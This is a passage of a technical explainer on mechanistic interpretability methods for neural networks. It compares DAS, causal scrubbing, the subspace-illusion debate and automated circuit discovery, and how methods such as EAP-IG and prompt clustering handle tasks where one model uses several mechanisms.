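Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that should answer "true" if the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. Their hypothesis had one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent, while alignments with whole neurons reached at most 73 per cent. By the third layer, even DAS's IIA was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

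### The addition task layer by layer

Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS for all seven hypotheses at each of GPT-2-small's twelve layers. They let *P* occupy 256 of the 4,608 dimensions of the residual stream, and got similar results with 64 and 128.

The scores suggested that the network represented the numbers separately through layer 4 and represented only their full sum at layer 11. Between those layers the scores changed gradually, and every hypothesis about a single number or a pair was only partly accurate. The two best hypotheses were that *P* is *X* + *Y* and that *P* is *Z*. They are compatible, since a network that has added the first two numbers still needs the third to compute the full sum.

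The hypothesis that *P* is the full sum scored 100 per cent at every layer, even where the network had not added any of the numbers. The 256 dimensions are enough to hold all the information the network uses about the three numbers, so swapping those dimensions replaces the whole problem and the network gives the source's total. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. A perfect IIA is therefore informative only if the hypothesis could have failed.

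The partial scores fit their conclusion that a layer's contents vary with the input, but averages alone don't prove it. The network could instead hold a quantity not on their list, such as a rounded sum, or hold *X* + *Y* in a form that no rotation can isolate. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to check whether the failures concentrate on particular inputs. Pîslar and colleagues then combined several hypotheses, each covering some of the inputs.

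### What a score of 70 per cent means

Very different situations can produce the same IIA. Suppose a hypothesis is right for 840 of the 1,000 sums, and a swap works only if both the base and the source are among them. About 0.84 × 0.84, or 71 per cent, of swaps will then succeed, and researchers could get a good explanation by identifying those 840 sums. But IIA would be about the same if roughly 30 per cent of the swaps involving each sum failed, and in that case there would be no such set to identify.

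The score also depends on how often a swap matches the prediction by chance. In a task with two possible answers, a network that answered at random whenever the hypothesis failed would still match the prediction in half of those cases. An IIA of 70 per cent would then mean that the hypothesis worked for only 40 per cent of pairs. Chance matches are rarer in the addition task, where the total can be anything from 3 to 30, but the base and the source still have the same *X* + *Y* in 6.7 per cent of pairs. The hypothesis predicts no change for these pairs, so swapping activations that have no effect on the output would score 6.7 per cent.

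A hypothesis can mislabel a variable even when its IIA is 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100 per cent. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and could split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The subspace therefore held the two words, and BERT had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the network that compares pairs of objects found no such split, which is good evidence that this network represents whether the objects match.

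### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed replacing everything that should make no difference according to the hypothesis and checking that the behaviour stays the same.

For the sum 1 + 2 + 3, the activations said to carry *P* could come from 2 + 1 + 9, whose first two numbers also add up to 3. Those said to carry *Z* could come from 8 + 6 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each variable, it picks a random input that gives the variable the same value, then does the same for whatever that variable depends on. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. A single run may therefore mix activations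 from many inputs.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than a single swap because it randomises any pathway the hypothesis leaves out. It is more lenient in another way, because it never changes a variable's value. A hypothesis in which every part of the network depends on the entire input permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. When the researchers tested the claim that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, the model kept 93 per cent of its performance. Adding claims about what those heads respond to lowered this to 72 per cent. The test also helped them improve an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. Their first version recovered 35 per cent of the model's performance, and a revised version that let information flow through additional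 pathways recovered 86 per cent.

These percentages are no easier to interpret than IIA. Even at 72 per cent, the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the same probability. The original model is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss once scrubbing disrupts it. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers later said their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret such numbers.

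*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits from left to right, and the experimenters tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had an error of 0, as did the order that swaps only the first two digits, which leaves every partial sum unchanged. For the other orders, the error increased with the number of partial sums they got wrong.

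But false hypotheses can pass when the network makes mistakes. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever the first digit is even, and is right half the time. A researcher wrongly claims that it uses the second digit. Scrubbing randomises the first digit and changes many individual answers, but half of them are still right, so average performance stays the same and the hypothesis passes. IIA avoids this particular error because it checks the output of every swap separately. In a discussion of the post, researchers suggested judging a hypothesis by the worst replacement it permits.

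### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for directions that make swaps succeed, and it might find some that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that simply copies its input *x*:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third seems to pass the input on.

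Now suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base and source differ along this direction because the disconnected unit differs by 4, and the swap adds half of that difference to each of the first two units. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third unit. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA would be 100 per cent, although neither of the first two units normally affects the output.

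Makelov and colleagues argue that this can easily happen in the MLP blocks of transformers. In GPT-2-small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in prompts such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. That research had found no important role for the MLP block of layer 8. They used DAS to find a direction for the signal in that block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the swap.

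| What they swapped | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column measures the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A value above 100 per cent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Without the disconnected part, the direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and that the residual stream direction is a real representation of the signal.

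Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit is supposed to be the genuine carrier, but part of its direction is disconnected too, because a change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third. Without that part, a swap from 1 to 5 changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would count the genuine direction as an illusion as well.

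They also consider the evidence from GPT-2-small weak. The model completes 91.6 per cent of the prompts correctly, so they read an IIA of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. The change in preference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one signal. Three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

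Makelov and colleagues also reported an experiment on factual recall in which they trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction can simply learn to produce the one answer it was trained on. Whichever side is right about the illusion, researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

Wu and colleagues don't think the illusory direction is wrong, and regard it as a second, equally valid description of how the network copies its input. Impossible activations are not a reason to prefer the third unit, since no input produces the (3, 2, 1) that comes from swapping along the illusory direction or the (1, 0, 5) that comes from copying the third unit. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because rotating its hidden layer exchanges the two directions. In GPT-2-small, however, such a rotation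 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Anyone who wants to know which components produce the behavior has good reason to reject an explanation that needs this. The results in the table are also a reason to look for a variable in the residual stream before trusting a direction inside an MLP block.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

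DAS requires the alignment map to be a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and each possible output must be reachable from some setting of that layer's activations. The network must solve the task and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

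The addition task shows roughly why the result holds. If the activations differ for every input, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the three numbers from the activations, adds *X* and *Y* itself, and puts the result in the coordinates reserved for *P*. After the swap, it looks up activations that make the rest of the network output 12. The swap succeeds, but the map has done the addition. The same method works for *Y* + *Z* or any other order.

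Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily such maps can be learned. They repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. With rotations, the IIA fell in the deeper layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with the more flexible map it was close to 100 per cent in every layer, so it no longer appeared to show where the network computes the two comparisons. The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

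Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and the same kind of prompt about two names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learn the task, but the flexible map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, measured on pairs not used to train the map. A high IIA with such a map is therefore no evidence that a network runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

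Despite the theorem, a flexible map can fail in practice. The hypothesis that the network just stores the first object in the pairs stayed near 50 per cent accuracy with all the maps. Sutter and colleagues think that their reversible network was too small to fit this hypothesis.

Limiting the map to rotations avoids the trivial result but assumes that networks encode variables along straight directions. There is growing evidence that networks encode some features in other ways, and a rotation would miss these. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers had already faced the same question about probes.

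Their own results still give some support to rotations. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. A flexible eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training.

Rotations can have this problem too. Choosing 256 dimensions out of 4,608 involves about 1.1 million adjustable numbers, which is a lot for a task with 1,000 inputs. But this much freedom does not make every hypothesis pass, since DAS could not find *X* on its own at layer 11. Running DAS on untrained networks is a more direct check. When Geiger and colleagues did this with small random networks on the task with pairs of objects, DAS did no better than chance. The score rose only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

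## Finding circuits when one task is handled in several ways

An interchange intervention tests an existing hypothesis, whereas in circuit discovery the researcher starts with only a behaviour and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. Programs now do most of this search, and they usually return one circuit for a whole set of prompts. That circuit can pass the standard test even if the network handles some of the prompts quite differently from others.

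### Removing connections one at a time

A program that looks for circuits treats the network as a graph, whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each component receives the sum of all earlier outputs and has an edge from every earlier component. GPT-2-small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). To corrupt a single edge, the program replaces one term in one component's sum with its value from another prompt, while all other components still receive the original value.

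Researchers used to search for circuits by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). One test case was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2-small completes with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so low numbers can also be correct completions.

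ACDC works backwards from the model's output to its input, testing one edge at a time. It corrupts the edge and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) averaged over all the prompts. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge and leaves it out of all later tests. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

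For the prompts about years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues report that its results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it tested the edges. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted prompts but found the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros.

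### The circuit faithfulness score

To test a finished circuit, researchers corrupt every edge outside it at once and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *G* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the difference between the model's logits for the right answer and for the answer that would be right for the corrupted prompt. Logits are the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. *m*(*G*) is the difference in the intact model, *m*(*C*) is the difference when only the circuit's edges keep their original values, and *m*(∅) is the difference when every edge is corrupted.

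Suppose the gap is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything corrupted and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The share of performance that a single patch restores is calculated in the same way, and both measures are equally unstable when the denominator is small.

The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some components work against the right answer, and a circuit without them might have a gap of 4.7, for a faithfulness of 1.2. A gap of −0.2 would give a faithfulness of −0.2, which is worse than corrupting the whole network. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the score for two purposes. They should look for a high score if they want the components that help with a task, but a score close to 1 if they want the network's full algorithm, including its mistakes.

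A score of 1 means that, on average, the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour on these prompts. The score doesn't show what the circuit computes, or whether it computes the same thing for every prompt.

### Estimating the scores from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that two forward passes through the network and one backward pass are enough. The score of an edge from component *u* to component *v* is

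$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where *z<sub>u</sub>* is the output of *u* on the original prompt and *z′<sub>u</sub>* is its output on the corrupted one. The loss *L* is usually just −*m*, so it rises as the model's performance falls. The gradient ∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L* is the rate at which the loss changes with small changes in the input to *v*. EAP multiplies this rate by the full size of the change, so it assumes that the effect grows in a straight line.

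This assumption can fail badly. Suppose an activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and *m* equals the activation, capped at 1. Corrupting the edge lowers *m* from 1 to 0. But when the activation is 3, changing it slightly doesn't change *m*, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG (integrated gradients), a variant that averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, typically five. In the example, the blends might give activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first activation and 0 at the others, which are all above 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. That is still too low, but the edge no longer looks useless, and more blends would bring the estimate closer to 1.

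On six tasks with GPT-2-small, circuits from EAP-IG were usually at least as faithful as those from EAP. The gap was large for prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with a plural verb. EAP's circuits for this task recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. But on indirect object identification, the task with the prompts about Mary and John, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

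Later comparisons disagree about how good the estimates are. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, EAP-IG did best on average, and measuring the exact effect of each edge did not always do better. One reason may be that the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when EAP-IG's circuits had to be as small as ACDC's, they recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million weights, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. EAP-IG makes it practical to analyse large models, but it often produces larger circuits.

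### What averaging hides

All these methods combine the prompts before they choose the edges. ACDC averages the divergence, while EAP and EAP-IG compute a score for each edge on each prompt and then take the mean:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e;\, x_i)$$

Averaging edge scores across prompts can merge two mechanisms into one circuit or miss the rarer one. Suppose a network relies on edge A for half of the prompts and on edge B for the other half, and each edge scores 1 where the network uses it and 0 elsewhere. Both average 0.5, so the circuit will probably include both, although no prompt needs both. An edge that scores 1 on only 5 per cent of prompts averages 0.05, so it may be left out while an edge with a minor effect of 0.1 on every prompt is included.

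Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced such a merger on purpose by mixing sums such as "10 + 50 =" with an unrelated task, entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "medicine". They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, half from each task, and kept the top 5 per cent of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then measured the faithfulness of this circuit, and of circuits found on one task alone, on 200 new prompts from each task.

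| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. The mixed circuit's edges show that the model handles the two tasks differently, which would be easy to miss from the scores alone. Of these edges, 15 per cent are shared only with the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only with the entity-binding circuit and 28 per cent with both. The other 2 per cent are in neither.

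The size of the circuits probably helps the method include both mechanisms. Five per cent of a million edges is about 50,000, which is easily enough for both but far too many for a person to read. A stricter limit might have forced the method to drop part of one task.

With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried, though some of the tasks were less separate to begin with. For example, the entity-binding circuit in Llama scored 0.50 on indirect objects. With plain EAP, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the two exceptions, the circuit for the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. So averaging doesn't always merge mechanisms, but you can't tell from the faithfulness score when it has.

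### Variants of a single task

Prompts that look like one task to a person may involve several mechanisms. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: arithmetic, entity binding, indirect object identification, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. Some variants of the prompt about Mary and John add a third person, reverse the order of the names, or replace them with "Person X" and "Person Y". The entity-binding variants change, for example, the number of boxes or the position of the box being asked about.

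They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin estimated by resampling the test prompts. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2-small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
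|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence completion shows no variation at all.

The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret, and some of the gaps are large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93. The eighth box's circuit does transfer to questions about the first. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such pairs one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Hanna and colleagues had seen one-way transfer between different tasks and thought it probably happened because one circuit was much larger. Size can't explain it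 here, because all the circuits have the same share of edges.

But a transfer can also fail simply because one search found a better circuit. In Llama, the circuit for prompts that name the recipient first scores 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts with the names reversed. The transfer still counts as a failure because the circuit found on the reversed prompts scores 0.99 on them.

The circuits' edges don't suggest separate mechanisms in the one-way pairs either. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.

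The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are better evidence. Three of them, one in each model, compare prompts that use names with prompts that use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead. In GPT-2-small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on the letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scores 0.60 on the names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Three more pairs compare the last of eight boxes with an earlier one, and the seventh compares prompts about three people with prompts that contain an extra sentence. The circuits in these pairs also share fewer edges, with overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48.

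Even so, some of the seven barely qualify. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box falls short by 5.9 percentage points on questions about the fourth, just above the noise margin of 5.3. That margin also doesn't account for the choice of prompts used to find the circuits, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different circuits.

### Circuits for single prompts

Another way to avoid averaging is to find a separate circuit for every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with ACC++, a method that traces why each attention head attends to a particular token.

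An attention head computes its attention to a token by comparing two residual-stream vectors through a fixed matrix. ACC++ splits this matrix into pairs of directions and calculates how much each earlier component wrote along each of them. It then removes these contributions, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become edges of the circuit. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads further upstream. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. Its circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2-small have 154 edges on average.

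Franco and colleagues wrote such prompts with both orders of the names and 15 different wordings, and clustered the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2-small, the circuits form two families, one for each order of the names, and the wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller families that depend on the wording. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two orders in GPT-2-small, though its experiments used features from sparse autoencoders.

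The two families in GPT-2-small share many of their heads. In both, head 9 of layer 9 copies the right name to the output, but it receives different signals. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 attends to the marked name. If the recipient comes first, that cue would pick out the wrong person, and the model relies instead on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

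A method that records only which components are connected can miss this, because the same edge can carry either signal. This might explain why the circuits that Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2-small transfer in one direction despite the difference in cues. On prompts that name the recipient first, the circuit for the opposite order scores 0.55, close to the 0.59 that the circuit for those prompts scores.

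The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the families. One language model wrote the descriptions, and another judged whether they fitted. In GPT-2-small, 63 per cent of the signals had a description that worked better than chance, but only 31 per cent did in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal, so the circuits have gaps wherever an MLP block contributes.

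### Many rules at work on one prompt

Separating the prompts helps most if the network uses one mechanism for each prompt. Language models don't seem to do arithmetic this way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights and concluded that they calculate with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules.

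"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" first used activation patching to find a circuit in Llama-3-8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on a similar score, with activations outside it fixed at their averages. The paper then examined individual neurons in the second half of the network and found that about 200 per layer were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range slightly more probable.

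No single rule of this kind determines the answer. Suppose a second neuron boosts answers that end in 8, so that both neurons boost 158, 168 and 178. If a third boosts answers below 165, only 158 is boosted by all three. The model adds up many small contributions like these and outputs the number with the largest total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons matched to one type of rule. Accuracy on the prompts that fit the rule fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other prompts. Other rules still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero.

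The 91 per cent figure is somewhat generous because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons and accepted a match if 60 per cent of the prompts overlapped. The causal test is stronger evidence. The result may also apply only to models that read a number such as 226 as one token, since a model that reads single digits could more easily learn the column method that children use.

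If this account is right, every sum draws on its own combination of rules and shares most of them with neighbouring sums, so sums don't fall into a few groups with one mechanism each. The whole process could also be called a single mechanism that adds up the effects of all the rules that apply. The circuits of Rai and colleagues can't settle this because they treat each MLP block, which contains many rules, as one node. Grouping the rules this way may be why circuits for different kinds of sum transfer so well.

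Factual recall may be similar. Rai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, who found that language models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms. Sorting the facts into groups would not separate these mechanisms, because they all contribute to the same answer. Similarly, later work on entity binding found three interacting mechanisms instead of one circuit.

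### Grouping the prompts before looking for circuits

For tasks where different prompts do rely on different mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then running an existing method on each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. The version they tested works as follows:

1. EAP-IG scores every edge separately for each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, the program marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score, ignoring signs. These edges become 1 and all others 0, so that prompts are compared by which edges matter and not by how much.
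3. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data in fewer dimensions, reduces this long list to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. The k-means algorithm sorts the prompts into *K* groups so that each prompt is close to the average of its group.
5. EAP-IG finds one circuit for each group.

The program's input does not include which task or variant a prompt comes from. As a control, Rai and colleagues also divided the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes.

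In all three models, every group the method produced contained prompts from only one task. For example, it split GPT-2-small's mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts into four indirect-object groups and three sequence groups. The circuits from these groups worked well on their own task but scored near zero on most prompts from the other. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks because each merged the two mechanisms again.

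Within a task, the method grouped prompts well for the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction. All the indirect-object prompts, and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts, landed in groups dominated by their own variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less clearly. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and, more weakly, in a fifth, while random groups produced this separation in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

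When the program set the number of groups itself, it split the prompts too finely, with a median of ten groups for mixtures of only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore fixed *K* at the true number of variants. Researchers wouldn't know this number in a real study, so the results within tasks show what the method can do under favourable conditions.

The groups partly agree with the single-prompt circuits of Franco and colleagues. In GPT-2-small, the groups for indirect objects roughly follow the order of the names, as the families of circuits did. In Qwen and Llama, prompts with either order share a group. The two methods use different scores, so their agreement on GPT-2-small makes it less likely that the split is a by-product of either method.

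A separate group is still weak evidence of a separate mechanism. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols, such as "10 + 50 =", from sums written in words, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?". Yet the circuit for each form scored at least 0.90 on the other. The model has to process the two forms differently, which could change the edge scores even if it adds the numbers in the same way. Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism.

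Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. The method doesn't describe what the prompts in a group have in common, so a researcher has to work that out from the examples or the circuit. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a researcher would need to know before using a group's circuit to predict the model's behavior.

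## Grouping inputs by where an explanation holds

Rai and colleagues sort prompts before forming any hypothesis about them. Researchers who already have a hypothesis can sort inputs more directly, by checking which swaps it predicts correctly. Li and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. They find an alignment map for the hypothesis.
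3. They swap activations between every pair of inputs in a sample and look for groups in which nearly all swaps come out as predicted.
4. They train a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups, a problem that Rai and colleagues leave open.

The third step can distinguish between hypotheses with the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It should find one large group if a hypothesis is right for most inputs, and only small groups if the failures are spread across all inputs.

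### A task with a known formula

Li and colleagues introduce the method on a small logic task. Each prompt contains five solved examples followed by a new sequence of six tokens, *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>5</sub>. The network has to say whether a certain formula is true of the new sequence:

$$o_1 = (t_2 \neq t_4), \qquad o_2 = (t_0 \neq t_5), \qquad o_3 = (t_1 = t_3)$$

$$o_4 = o_1 \land o_2, \qquad o_5 = o_4 \lor o_3$$

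The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". For the sequence a, b, c, b, d, a, the third and fifth tokens differ, so *o*<sub>1</sub> is true. The first and last tokens are the same, so *o*<sub>2</sub> and *o*<sub>4</sub> are false. But the second and fourth tokens match, so *o*<sub>3</sub> is true and the right answer is "true".

GPT-2-small learned this task from prompts and answers alone and got 99.7 per cent of test cases right. Its answers can't show how it computes them, because another formula, (*o*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>) ∧ (*o*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *o*<sub>3</sub>), gives the same result in every case.

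The first step removes the few inputs that the network gets wrong. If they stayed in, a failed swap could be due to an ordinary mistake by the network rather than a fault in the hypothesis. Removing them means that the explanation covers only inputs the network gets right. This limitation hardly matters at 99.7 per cent accuracy, but it would for a task that the network often fails.

For the second step, Li and colleagues started with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis whose only variable is the answer, *o*<sub>5</sub>. It predicts that swapping the activations that carry *o*<sub>5</sub> will always produce the source's answer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a single direction that carries *o*<sub>5</sub> at each layer and token. DAS found a nearly perfect direction at the end of the prompt, where the network must have computed the answer. It also found an earlier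 one, at token 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

Unlike the full-sum hypothesis in the addition task, this one could fail, because a single direction at one token has little capacity to encode the whole problem. A score of 0.78 is well above chance but too low to support the claim that this direction encodes the answer. Li and colleagues consider such intermediate scores the ones worth investigating, because a nearly perfect score may mean that the hypothesis needs no repair, and a chance-level score suggests that the alignment map is useless.

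### The interchangeability graph

The third step begins with a stricter test than a single swap. Two inputs *i* and *j* are interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions come out as the hypothesis predicts, for every variable *X* in the hypothesis:

$$N_{X \leftarrow i}(j) = H_{X \leftarrow i}(j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad N_{X \leftarrow j}(i) = H_{X \leftarrow j}(i)$$

As before, *N* is the network, *H* is the hypothesis, and the subscript names the variable and the source of its new value. The results form an interchangeability graph, in which each point is an input and an edge joins every interchange-consistent pair. The density of a set of inputs *S* is the share of its possible pairs that have an edge:

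$$\text{density}(S) = \frac{\text{number of edges within } S}{|S|\,(|S|-1)/2}$$

Density can't be higher than the IIA over the same pairs, and it is usually lower. If a swap works from *i* to *j* but fails from *j* to *i*, the pair adds one success out of two to the IIA and nothing to the density.

A clique is a set of inputs in which every pair has an edge. The hypothesis passes every test on a clique, so the largest clique is the largest set of sampled inputs that the hypothesis explains perfectly.

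### From perfect subsets to dense groups

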